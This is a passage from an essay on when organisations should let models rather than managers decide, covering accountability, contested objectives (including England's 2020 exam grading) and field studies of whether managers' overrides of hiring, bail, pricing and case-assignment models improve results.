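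The argument should not depend on IBM's authority. A commenter on Masley's blog objects that people are held accountable to change bad behaviour, and that training does this to an AI. Training can prevent the next mistake, but it does not help a dismissed employee who wants to know why it happened and who will put it right.

A better reply is that a person can be accountable for a model without deciding each case. A bank's head of lending can choose the formula, set the cut-off, monitor defaults and explain all of this to a regulator. Sharing that responsibility more widely is risky. The consultant Guy Pearce tells Bonderud that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability".

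A signature also does not ensure that the person who signs can explain the decision. In Hill's example, an executive approves a briefing after a key assumption has dropped out of it, and takes the blame for an omission made lower in the organisation. Accountability therefore requires a named person who understands the system and can stop it. A person needs to decide each case only when the explanation depends on the details of that case, as it does when a company dismisses someone for misconduct.

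### Where overrides should help

If defenders of discretion are right, overrides should improve results most where managers know things the data omit. A manager who has visited the supplier or spoken to the customer should add more than one who has only the figures the model uses. Overrides made for a specific reason, such as a closed road, should do better than those based on general unease. Managers' advantage should shrink once the organisation starts recording the missing facts, and grow for a time after a sudden change that is not yet in the model's data.

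## The case that the objective is a political choice

People in an organisation often want different results, but the cases for following the model and for trusting the manager both assume that everyone wants the same one. A finance director may want a factory to earn more while the head of personnel wants it to keep its staff. The argument that automation is a political matter starts from disagreements like this one and has six steps.

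1. A model can be better than a manager only at producing a particular outcome, such as more revenue or fewer defaults.
2. Somebody chose that outcome and could have chosen another.
3. Organisations contain groups with different aims, and these groups often agree on what to do without agreeing on why.
4. While managers decide case by case, the organisation can leave the disagreement unsettled.
5. If the organisation takes the managers out, whoever writes the model's objective settles the disagreement for every case.
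6. An organisation can therefore automate such a decision only if its members agree on the objective or somebody has the power to impose one.

No single author makes the whole argument. Recht's point that choosing a metric already determines the best action covers the first two steps. Organisation theorists supply the third, and writers on public policy have done the most to work out its consequences for automation.

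### Three plans for a factory

Suppose a company has to reorganise a factory and is considering three plans.

| Plan | Profit | Staff kept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | 80 |
| B | 8 million | 100 |
| C | 7 million | 70 |

Everyone can reject plan C, because plan A earns more and keeps more staff. Plan B earns 2 million less than A but keeps 20 more people, so each extra job costs the company 100,000. Someone who thinks a job is worth more than that should choose B, and someone who thinks it is worth less should choose A. A better forecast could change the 100,000 figure, but choosing between A and B would still require a judgement about how much a job is worth.

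The directors can agree on B for different reasons, without naming a figure. One may care about the town, another may expect to need the staff again when orders recover, and a third may want to avoid a strike. A model that picks the plan with the highest score needs a figure, just as Zalando's discount tool needs a weight for revenue against profit.

Suppose the company has ten factories that all face this choice, and each factory's manager decides. If six choose A and four choose B, the company earns 92 million and keeps 880 staff. A model that scores the plans by putting the same value on every job will choose the same plan for all ten factories. The company will earn 100 million and keep 800 staff if that value is below 100,000, or earn 80 million and keep 1,000 if it is above. The company could instead set the model to earn as much as possible while keeping at least 880 staff, which would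 reproduce the managers' result. But then somebody would have to choose the number 880 and defend it, which nobody had to do when the managers decided separately.

### Agreeing on what to do

Cyert and March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) is the classic source for the claim that organisations have no single aim. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes its central line: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." Cyert and March describe a firm as a coalition whose members get different things for taking part, such as money, authority or a promise about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business-school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organisations over finance and accounting. Cyert and March argue that firms acquire goals mainly through such promises. If they are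 right, a company's goals are a collection of commitments to different people, possibly without anyone having checked that they are consistent.

In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) argued that officials compare only a few policies and find out what they value by choosing among them. Under the textbook method, an official dealing with inflation would first list every value at stake, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and work out how much of each was worth how much of the others. The official would then compare every possible policy.

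In the passage on *The Test of 'Good' Policy*, Lindblom argues that when officials disagree about values, the test of a good policy is whether they agree on the policy itself. Congress, for example, kept extending old-age insurance, possibly because liberals wanted stronger federal welfare programmes while conservatives hoped to weaken unions' demands for private pensions. Trying to make the two sides agree on the purpose as well would only have started a needless argument. Lindblom concludes that an official can reasonably defend a policy "without being able to specify what it is good for".

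Judges can agree on who should win a case, and on a narrow reason for it, while disagreeing about the principle behind the reason. Lawyers call this an incompletely theorized agreement, a term from Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). When judges get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Sunstein considers such agreements a source of social stability and a way for people with deep differences to show each other respect.

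### What automation forces people to state

An agreement of this kind produces a decision but no objective, and machine learning usually needs one. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, point out that policymakers who adopt such a system have to specify what it should optimise. They must therefore be more explicit about their aims, and may expose trade-offs that had been hidden. Coyle and Weller expect that governments may need to hold public debates about how much weight to give competing aims.

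The economist Diane Coyle argues in a Brookings article, *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* (2020), that a government has to state its objective to automate a decision. People who disagree about whether prison should punish or reform can still agree on sentencing guidelines. Similarly, a government lending to businesses during the pandemic might want to help the firms with the most employees or the firms most likely to repay, and it can set criteria for the loans without choosing between these aims. But to automate the lending, Coyle argues, it has to say whether it wants to save jobs, maximise repayments or give some weight to each.

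This claim is slightly too strong. If officials have agreed that any firm with fewer than 250 staff may borrow up to 50,000, a programmer can automate the rule without knowing its purpose. The government needs an objective only when it wants a model to go beyond the rule, such as by ranking the eligible firms when money runs short. Even then, an official could tell a language model to "balance jobs against repayment" without giving weights. The model would still rank some firms above others, so its training would determine how it weighed jobs against repayment.

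Coyle also makes an exception for decisions where the people affected and the people running the system want the same thing. Banks and their customers both want to stop fraud, and doctors and patients both want an accurate diagnosis. The exception is valid but narrower than it looks, because people who share a goal may still disagree about what to give up for it. A bank that blocks more suspicious payments stops more fraud but also delays more honest customers, and the bank and its customers may disagree about how much delay to accept.

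### England's exam grades in 2020

Coyle's main example is the grading of English school students in 2020. In March the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. More than a million students had been due to take the exams, which included the A levels used for university admissions. Gavin Williamson's *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier* (2020), dated 31 March, directed the exam regulator, Ofqual, to have grades calculated from schools' judgements. As far as possible, the distribution of grades was to follow "a similar profile to that in previous years". Students could appeal if someone had used the wrong data or misapplied the process, but not because they disagreed with a teacher's view of their ability.

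Teachers gave each student a grade and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains why the regulator did not simply use the teachers' grades. Those grades would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade at A level, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year, and some schools had graded more generously than others. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their students would do on a good day.

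Ofqual's model therefore predicted a distribution of grades for each school in each subject. It started from the school's past results and adjusted them if that year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous years' students. The teachers' rankings then decided who got which grade. Suppose the model predicted one A, four Bs and no A* for a school's 20 chemistry students. In outline, the student ranked first would get the A, even if she was the best chemist the school had ever taught.

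The method could not give reliable predictions for very small groups, so Ofqual put more weight on teachers' grades where a school had few students in a subject. Coyle notes that this helped private schools with small classes. When the results came out on 13 August, many thousands of students had lower grades than their teachers had given them, particularly at state schools in poor areas, and some lost their university places. The government gave way within days. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

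Coyle concludes that preventing grade inflation school by school was "fundamentally in conflict" with fairness to individuals. She adds that the government had not stated the first aim publicly beforehand, and that statisticians might otherwise have warned of the consequences. She is mistaken about the lack of a public statement, since the government's page *Direction issued to the Chief Regulator of Ofqual* (2020) has a publication date of 3 April, and on 15 April Ofqual (2020) opened a consultation on how to standardise the grades.

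The correction is a reason to doubt that stating an objective will reveal its trade-offs. This objective had been public for four months, but few students could have worked out from the phrase "a similar profile" that they might lose a grade because of how their school had done in earlier years. Ofqual published its full account of the method only on results day. The public would have learned much more from a June forecast of how many students would lose grades, and at which schools, than from the stated objective.

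The government's ranking of its aims also became clearer only late, much as Lindblom would have expected. In *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier 13 August* (2020), Williamson recalled telling Parliament in March that his "over-riding priority" was for students to receive grades that reflected their work. In his direction to Ofqual two weeks after that statement, he asked for a stable distribution of grades but did not say which aim should give way if the two conflicted.

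Ofqual's main reason for adjusting the grades was fairness between students in the same year, so it did not think it was sacrificing fairness. Without an adjustment, a student with a strict teacher could lose a university place to an equally good student whose teacher was generous. In July, Ofqual's *Reflections on the summer symposium* (2020) had described the aim as "a level playing field" for students from different schools.

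In a normal year, exams largely reconcile a stable grade distribution with fairness to individuals, because they show which students at a weak school are outstanding. Much of the conflict in 2020 therefore came from missing information. A model that correctly predicted every student's exam result would have achieved both aims. No such model existed, so somebody had to choose who would be disadvantaged by the errors. Under Ofqual's method, it was strong students at schools with poor records, while teachers' grades disadvantaged students with strict teachers and people from earlier years who had earned the same grade when it was harder to get.

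Ofqual measured the model's errors by testing it on 2019 data. In 51 of the 55 A levels tested, the model came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of students. But this measure counts a B as accurate even for a student who earned an A and needs it for a university place, and the tests could not show which students should bear the risk of such an error.

### Recht's conditions

Recht (2026), in *The Irrational Decision*, argues that only people can settle questions that are basically political or about values. According to a critical review by Kun (2026), who writes about mathematics for programmers, Recht would allow optimisation where success has an unambiguous, measurable and stable definition that can be expressed as an optimisation problem. The people concerned must also agree that the mathematical answer is good enough in practice, and must keep the power to change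 the rules. The factory plans fail this test because the company has no agreed way of combining profit and jobs, even though both are easy to count.

Kun largely accepts this but complains that computers play only a minor part in the book. Its examples of failure, such as the misuse of statistical tests in medicine, could all have happened with pencil and paper. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to the six-step argument, because a handbook that tells managers what to do in every case lets its author settle the objective too. In practice, a clerk can bend a handbook for a hard case, and a company would need many clerks to apply it to millions of cases, but software removes both limits.

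In another review, *Messy people vs authoritarian systems*, Hedgecock finds that Recht says little about who owns the data and the systems. This gap is significant because ownership is one source of the power to impose an objective.

### Are stated objectives better than hidden ones?

Defenders of models reply that an organisation acts on some objective whether or not it admits to one. A manager who chooses plan B has in effect valued a job at 100,000 or more. If nobody states the figure, different managers may use different figures, which can be wasteful. Suppose that keeping 20 jobs would cost 4 million at one factory and 1 million at another. The first manager keeps the jobs and the second cuts them. If they had done the opposite, the company would have kept the same number of jobs and saved 3 million. A director who cares only about profit should prefer that, a union official who cares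 about the total number of jobs should not mind, and only the staff at the first factory would have a reason to object.

Hidden objectives can also conceal injustice. Coyle cites a model that would let American courts cut the jail population by 40% with no more reoffending than under judges' bail decisions, although it might refuse bail to a higher proportion of minority defendants. Some scholars answer that a court could require the model to grant bail to equal proportions of different groups, and that it would still do better than judges. The requirement would be written down, so anyone could dispute it.

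Coyle accepts that stating objectives openly might be healthy in the long run but expects it to be uncomfortable. She writes that compromises "work by politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions". She also doubts that stating an objective will win over people who already distrust the police and the courts.

The dispute over objectives predates machine learning. In the 1960s the US government adopted a budgeting system that tied spending to stated goals. *What is a rational choice* reports that Lindblom's followers said the system caused needless friction by seeking agreement on final objectives when bargaining over means would have been enough. The article itself holds that decision-makers need some reference to ends.

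Openness matters most when the people affected have no part in the compromise. A defendant never agreed to the values that a judge applies at a bail hearing, and has good reason to want them in writing. By contrast, the members of Congress who extended old-age insurance could each see what they were getting, and would have gained little from debating its purpose. An organisation can also make a trade-off visible without deciding in advance how much weight each goal gets. For example, it could give its directors a model's estimate that plan B costs 100,000 per extra job and let them choose. They could no longer avoid knowing the cost, but they could still vote for the same plan for different reasons.

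### Is agreement on the options enough?

Automation does not always need as much agreement as the sixth step requires. Lindblom's test is enough for a single decision. For example, a director who values a job at 120,000 and another who values it at 500,000 both prefer plan B to plan A, so a model that picks B satisfies both.

But companies mostly automate decisions they make many times. When a later plan would save jobs at 300,000 each, the two directors will disagree. They could agree about every conceivable plan only if they agreed on the value of a job. Real plans cover a limited range, however. If every director's figure lies between 120,000 and 500,000, the model can keep jobs that cost less than 120,000 to save, cut those that cost more than 500,000, and refer the rest to the directors. How much work this saves depends on how many plans fall between those two figures.

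People can also agree on a procedure. Hedgecock reports that Recht credits game theory with improving the allocation of school places and medical training posts. A system for school places can use each family's own ranking of schools, so families need not agree on what makes a school good. But they do have to accept some rule about who gets priority at a popular school, such as one favouring families who live nearby.

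The sixth step therefore needs amending. An organisation can automate a contested decision without a shared objective if its members accept either the procedure or the model's decisions in the cases it is likely to handle. But they need to know beforehand what those decisions will be, because people who accept a procedure in April may reject it in August when they see their own grades.

### Managers with aims of their own

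Leaving a decision to a manager does not give every group a say in it. A factory manager might choose plan A to earn a bonus, or plan B because her friends work at the factory. Gibbons quotes the economist Oliver Williamson, who called this "subgoal pursuit" and thought managers usually did it by distorting what they reported. England's teachers wanted the best for their own students, and nobody had chosen them to weigh that against the interests of students at other schools. A job applicant has no more control over a recruiter's preferences than over the weights in a formula.

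This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks of discretion as a kind of democracy. It is a weaker argument for the model, because the person who writes the objective may be a manager with the same private interests, whose choice of weight affects all ten factories instead of one. But a union or a regulator can find and challenge a single written weight more easily than the habits of ten managers.

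Automation also gives managers a new reason to distort information. Cyert and March expected people in firms to slant their reports to influence decisions, and managers can do the same when a model makes the decision. Suppose the company values a job at 75,000. Plan A then scores 16 million and plan B 15.5 million, so the model picks A. If a manager who wants B reports that it would earn 9 million instead of 8, its score rises to 16.5 million and the model picks B. Ofqual's use of rankings partly guarded against this, because a teacher who gives every student a generous grade still cannot rank them all first.

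### The right to impose an objective

Political decisions can be legitimate even though they rarely have everyone's agreement. A company's owners may tell its managers to maximise profit within the law, even if the staff would prefer another goal. A legislature may pass a policy that nearly half the voters oppose. In the exams case, Williamson openly used a power that Parliament had granted in 2009. Calling an objective political is therefore not in itself a criticism, but it does raise the question of who had the right to choose the objective, which may have a satisfactory answer.

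However, a right to decide does not ensure that people will accept the result. Gibbons cites the management writer Chester Barnard, who observed in 1938 that good executives do not issue orders that people cannot or will not obey. The government's legal power over grades was never in much doubt, but ministers had to abandon the standardisation process, which "did not command public confidence", according to Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*.

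Legislatures also often name several objectives and leave someone else to rank them. Ofqual is required by law both to maintain standards and to promote public confidence. In December 2020 its acting chief regulator announced, in the *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP* (2020), that it would put public confidence first for 2021, which she called unprecedented. Ofqual had consulted students, parents, schools and universities before deciding. Nobody had asked for a standard harsher than in 2019 or more generous than in 2020, so the dispute was about where to settle between the two. Ofqual planned to be about as generous as in 2020, when the share of A levels graded A or A* had risen by 13 percentage points.

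## Do managers' overrides improve results?

Companies rarely learn whether an override helped, because they see only what happened after it. A shop that cuts the price of a coat learns how many it sells at the lower price, but not how many it would have sold at the higher one. In five field studies, researchers have estimated what would have happened without the override. Three are experiments at an online fashion retailer, a car-parts retailer and an environmental regulator. The other two, on hiring and bail, compare managers who dealt with similar cases.

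Researchers also have to choose a measure of success. If a manager values something that the measure leaves out, which economists call an omitted payoff, a sensible override can look like a mistake. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, warn that in almost every application the data do not capture all of a decision-maker's goals and information. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, think machine learning will be useful in bail decisions only if researchers specify "the scope of payoff functions", meaning everything that counts as a gain or a loss.

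Zalando's pricing algorithm, which maximises profit while meeting a revenue target, shows how omitting a payoff can mislead researchers. A coat might bring in revenue of 100 and a profit of 20 at full price, or revenue of 160 and a profit of 12 with a discount. A researcher who measures only profit will count a manager's discount as a mistake that cost 8. But if the company needs revenue of 150 from the coat, only the discount meets the target. The manager could still be wrong if the company could have raised the missing 50 by discounting another product at a cost of 3. Evidence that overrides are bad is therefore convincing only if no plausible omitted payoff would make them good.

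### Recruiters and judges

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that were hiring for the same low-skilled service job. The researchers could not name the job but compared it to data entry or call-centre work. The firms struggled to keep staff. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, even though the first few weeks were paid training. The firms gradually adopted an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, using questions that had previously predicted success in the job. Recruiters saw the rating but could still hire any applicant.

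Because locations adopted the test at different times, Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it. In the 2017 revision of their paper, they estimate that the test lengthened the average stay by just over 25%. When they counted only workers who had already left, the gain was about 14%.

The test clearly contained useful information, so Hoffman and colleagues examined whether recruiters improved on it. They counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired one applicant while another with a better rating went without a job, and divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible. For instance, if five green and five yellow applicants compete for four jobs, a recruiter who hires three greens and one yellow has passed over two greens for that yellow, which makes two exceptions. Hiring four yellows would have made 20, so the exception rate is 10%. The average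 rate in the study was 22%.

Among 445 recruiters, an exception rate about 10 percentage points above average was associated with hires who stayed about 6% less time, after adjusting for the location and for the number and quality of applicants. By the same estimate, a firm whose recruiters made few exceptions (the 10th percentile) would keep its workers about 15% longer than one whose recruiters made many (the 90th). This suggests that recruiters did not make exceptions only when they knew something useful, because then those who made more exceptions should have hired at least as well as the others.

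Recruiters did not make exceptions at random, so other explanations are possible. The data do not show job offers, so a recruiter may have hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had turned the job down. But the pattern was the same in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a recruiter passed over one month and the firm hired later. Among these, greens stayed 14% longer and yellows 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

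A recruiter might knowingly hire someone who will leave sooner but work faster. To check for this, Hoffman and colleagues used data on output per hour for 62,427 workers at six of the firms, about a quarter of all hires. Recruiters who made more exceptions did not hire faster workers. The estimates are consistent with a gain of at most about 1% in hourly output for a recruiter whose exception rate was 10 points above average, which is small compared with a 6% shorter stay. Output per hour does not measure how well workers did each task, so these recruiters could still have hired people who were better in other ways, such as being more polite on the phone. However, the test's vendor advertised it as a way to reduce turnover, which the firms had good reason to want.

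This comparison shows that recruiters who made many exceptions did worse, but it cannot show how many recruiters made good exceptions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) comes closer to answering that question for bail judges. It covers 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020.

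A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The city's model adds up points for facts such as age and earlier arrests, then recommends release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations. By law they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or another arrest before the case ends.

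A judge may override the model because she is more lenient than its designers, or because she disagrees with it about who is risky. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the model at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated what the misconduct rate would have been had the model released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who ranked defendants in the same order as the model would therefore have the same misconduct rate as the model, however lenient or strict she was.

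The model would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody can observe what they would have done if free. Angelova and colleagues therefore estimated the model's misconduct rate by comparing judges. Within a shift, defendants were assigned to judges almost at random, so judges on the same shift saw similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants with scores below some cut-off, judges who released 80% had a misconduct rate of 16% among those they released, and judges who released 90% had a rate of 15%. Extending a straight line through these two points to 100% gives a rate of 14%. This is the estimated rate if everyone in the group were released, including the people whom some judges detained, so it is also the estimated rate for a model that releases everyone below that cut-off. Angelova and colleagues repeated the calculation for a range of cut-offs.

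Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the model when they overrode it, and 10% did better. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 offences a year. The result depends on extending the line correctly, but the line usually doesn't have to be extended far, because some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. When the researchers extended the line only to the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the model.

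They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. This is one of the study's least certain estimates. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%.

The better judges do not seem to have been lucky, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half. They overrode the model about as often as the other judges did and treated the facts included in the score in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the better judges differed in how they used information not included in the score. Years of experience made no clear difference, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

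Bail suits this kind of study because the law gives judges a single aim. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that a judge passing sentence may also consider remorse and what the crime deserves. But a bail judge might still care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, so Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. After this weighting, 91% of judges still did worse than the model. Concern for racial fairness does not explain the result either, because judges who predicted misconduct better than the model also tended to have smaller gaps between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

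Judges may have had reasons that the law excludes, such as sparing a defendant the loss of a job. Angelova and colleagues looked for signs of this by repeating the analysis for defendants of different races, ages and education levels, and for more and less serious charges. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the model. A hidden preference for one of these groups is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though sympathy for individual defendants might.

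Judges also have their own careers to think about. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Fear of blame is a plausible reason. If so, judges value something that the misconduct measure omits, but the public has no reason to value it. An omitted payoff justifies an override only if the organisation, or the people it serves, would want the manager to consider it.

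### Prices and products

Zalando tested its category managers' price overrides by blocking some of them. Each manager looks after part of the range and can lower an algorithm's price but not raise it, and must choose one discount for all countries. In two experiments that Huelden and colleagues reported in March 2024, managers proposed discounts as usual, but the company did not apply them to randomly chosen groups of similar products. The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. For this experiment, the company ranked overrides by the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's, and included only the worse half. The second lasted 13 days, covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and included overrides of every quality.

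The table shows how blocking changed the results for products on which managers had proposed an override.

| Overrides blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, worse half only | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment, all | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, worse half | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, better half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

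The 237% increase was a modest sum of money. It is a large percentage because the average profit without the block would have been small, with some of these products making a profit and others a loss. In the second experiment, the worse half of the overrides were of the same kind, and blocking them raised profit by only 11%, which could be chance. Bad overrides at Zalando probably did harm, but how much is very uncertain.

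The result for all overrides is also too imprecise to show that they made no difference. Given the margin of error, blocking them could have changed profit by anything from a 29% fall to a 4% rise. The second experiment's clearest result is for the better half, where blocking managers' discounts cut the company's profit on those products by about a third.

Blocking the better half of the overrides reduced both revenue and profit, so those overrides were worth having whatever Zalando's revenue target was. In the first experiment, blocking overrides raised profit but reduced revenue by 60%. Whether the managers were wrong depends on how badly Zalando needed that revenue and how cheaply it could have raised the same amount on other products. A fairer comparison would hold revenue constant, as Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant for judges.

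The second experiment partly answers this, because it covered the whole product range. Huelden and colleagues believe that the algorithm lowered other prices slightly to make up for the missing discounts. Across all products, revenue and profit each fell by about 4%, but neither change was statistically significant. Blocking every override therefore produced no measurable gain in either. The two-week experiment was also too short to show what happened to unsold clothes, which a fashion retailer may have to discount more heavily at the end of the season.

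At the car-parts retailer, merchants who overrode a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, according to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020). Their overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining ones. One likely reason is that a new part has a short sales history, so the tool has little data to learn from, while a merchant may know which new cars are selling well. For brake pads that have been on sale for ten years, the sales record probably contains most of what the merchant knows.

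Some of the losses on older parts could be due to a benefit that the retailer did not count. A merchant may insist on stocking a slow-selling part because a garage would take all its business elsewhere if the shop did not have it. The profit on that part does not include the value of keeping the garage as a customer. Counting that value would make the merchants' overrides look better, so its omission gives no reason to doubt the gains on growing products.

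### Assigning cases to staff

Peru's environmental regulator went further than blocking overrides and took a decision away from managers. Its team leaders normally decide which legal analyst handles each case against a firm accused of breaking environmental rules. In 2023 the agency had a large backlog, so it wrote a program to assign cases based on how complex each one was, how soon it would expire and how long each stage should take. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, compared 56 analysts randomly assigned to receive the program's lists with 39 who received cases from managers. Together, the two groups had 1,405 cases to finish between August and December 2023.

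Analysts finished on time 44.1% of the cases managers assigned and 37.8% of those the program assigned. After adjusting for differences between sectors, cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the program reduced timely completion by 5 percentage points, against an overall average of about 40%. The evidence is fairly weak because the estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and is not significant without the adjustments for cases and analysts.

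The managers tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts, while the program spread those cases more evenly. The program did about as well as the managers on simple cases but nearly 10 points worse on complex ones. This difference between simple and complex cases is also significant only at the 10% level, but it fits the explanation that the managers did better because they knew which analysts could cope with difficult work.

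A better program might have closed the gap. The agency ran this one in June, before it had hired 34 of the analysts, so the program made lists for them before anyone knew their experience. Years of experience are easy to record, and the researchers had the figures for most analysts. Managers also knew things that are harder to record, such as how well someone wrote or worked under pressure. Ferreira and Cermeño León acknowledge that managers may have done unusually well in the experiment because they had fewer analysts than usual to think about.

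Managers also could not correct the program's lists, so the experiment shows what happened when they lost their discretion, not how well they would have overridden the program. The agency might have done best by letting the program propose a list and the managers change it. A milder use of the same program did help. It showed analysts a suggested completion date for some randomly chosen cases, which raised timely completion by about 4 points. The benefit appeared mainly among cases that managers had assigned, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

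In Peru, the completion rate may understate the program's benefits, because the agency also wanted to share work out more fairly and the completion rate does not measure fairness. However, the number of cases per analyst varied about as much under the program as under the managers, so any gain in fairness must have come from sharing out the difficult cases. The managers' analysts could have saved time by doing worse work, but Ferreira and Cermeño León found no clear difference in fines, in the share of firms that appealed or in what happened to the fines on appeal. This check is incomplete, because a case that an analyst never finishes cannot lead to a fine.

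### When overrides help and when they harm

On average, overrides made results worse in hiring, bail and car parts, and blocking all overrides at Zalando brought no clear benefit. But a minority of judges, half of Zalando's overrides and the merchants' decisions on growing products did better than the model.

Extra information was not enough to make an override good. The recruiters who departed most from the test hired worse, even though they could interview applicants. Bail judges in the city usually decided from a written report before they saw the defendant, yet some of them beat the model. These two studies suggest that meeting people matters less than whether the extra information predicts the outcome and whether the manager can tell useful facts from distracting ones.

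Overrides seem to help most when past data are a poor guide. This would explain the merchants' success with growing products, and it may apply to fashion too, where Zalando's category managers follow trends that the algorithm may not pick up in time. But Huelden and colleagues suggest another reason for the managers' success, which is that they can exceed the limits Zalando places on the algorithm's weekly price changes to prevent expensive errors. The better overrides were those that the company's forecasts had rated highly. In some cases, then, the manager may have added little private information and simply been allowed to make a price change that the algorithm was not. Zalando could keep that benefit by relaxing the limits when a manager and the forecast agree.

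Overrides did the most harm on routine decisions with a long record of similar cases. A mature car part has years of sales data, and the job test used the results of many earlier workers in the same job.

Professional skill does not guarantee good overrides. Angelova and colleagues cite research on patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which most departures from the medical guidelines had no measurable justification. Hoffman and colleagues, however, expect private information to be more valuable in complex jobs than in the one they studied. They cite evidence that expert reviewers of scientific proposals notice promise that does not show up in applicants' CVs or publication figures.

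It is also hard to tell which managers to trust. The judges in the bail study decided about 600 cases each on average. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of the judges beat the model, but they could not reliably say how well each judge had done. Most companies have fewer comparable decisions per manager, so a rule that lets only the best managers override would often pick the wrong people. It may be easier to sort overrides by type, as Zalando did with its ranking and the car-parts study did with product age.

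### How far the results apply to language models

Each model in these studies did one narrow job, such as rating applicants or setting a discount, and worked from data already in a fixed form. In the bail study, much of the judges' private information was in the written report. The report covered the details of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless and sometimes a court officer's concerns about mental illness or threats to a victim. The points system did not use any of this, but a language model could.

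That might not be enough to match the best judges. Angelova and colleagues turned parts of the report into data and used them, along with the facts in the score, to predict the better judges' decisions. The predicted decisions captured little of those judges' advantage over the model. The researchers' categories may have missed details that a language model would notice, or the judges may have combined the details in ways that a simple prediction could not reproduce, but the study cannot show which.

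Angelova and colleagues also compared the judges with a machine-learning model that combined the same facts as the points system in more complex ways. At the same release rates, the model reduced misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points. An estimated 95% of judges did worse than the model, and 90% did worse than the points system. The difference is within the margin of error, but it is in the direction that Berger and colleagues' formula predicts. If a language model predicts better still, even fewer judges should be able to improve on it.

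But the seller of the job test had chosen its questions by comparing applicants' answers with their later performance, and the city had tested its bail score on local defendants. Without similar checks on a language model, we can't assume that 90% of managers would do worse than the model when they override it.

Organisations also use language models for work in which success is harder to measure than in bail or pricing. When a manager rejects a model's draft of a letter to an angry customer, the company can measure how quickly the customer replied or whether they asked for a refund. It is much harder to measure whether the letter was honest or whether the customer will recommend the company to a friend. Even a well-designed study often could not show that the override was a mistake, because there are so many payoffs that the study might omit.

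For more routine uses, a company can test whether overrides improve results. If a language model recommends which refunds to pay, the company could record every override by its staff, apply a random half of them, and compare costs and complaints between the two halves a few months later. It could not run such a test on a one-off decision, such as how to reorganise its sales team, because it would have nothing to compare the result with.

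## Why managers reject advice that is better than their own judgement

Researchers can measure the harm done by bad overrides without learning why managers make them, but a company needs to know why before it can choose a remedy. More information about the model's record might help a manager who has misjudged the model, but not one who knows the model is right and gains by ignoring it. A manager who wants something the model leaves out may not be making a mistake.

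### Aversion to algorithms, and its opposite

Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use a model's advice. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) credits the term to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people wrongly avoid a model after seeing it make a mistake. One mistake is poor evidence against a model. Even a model that is right 85% of the time has about an 80% chance of making a mistake in its first ten recommendations, so a manager who gives up after the first mistake will give up on almost any model.

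In other experiments, however, people preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from a person (Logg et al., 2019, cited in Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca). Both findings can be true, because choosing between two advisers is different from choosing between an adviser and oneself. A manager may trust a pricing model more than a consultant and still trust her own judgement most.

Aversion is also stronger when outcomes are uncertain or the task seems subjective, and weaker when people can make small changes to the model's output, according to the research that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca review. If a manager distrusts the model because of one memorable error, showing her its full record should reduce that distrust. If she keeps overriding the model even though she knows how accurate it is, her incentives are probably the cause.

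### Overriding to look skilled

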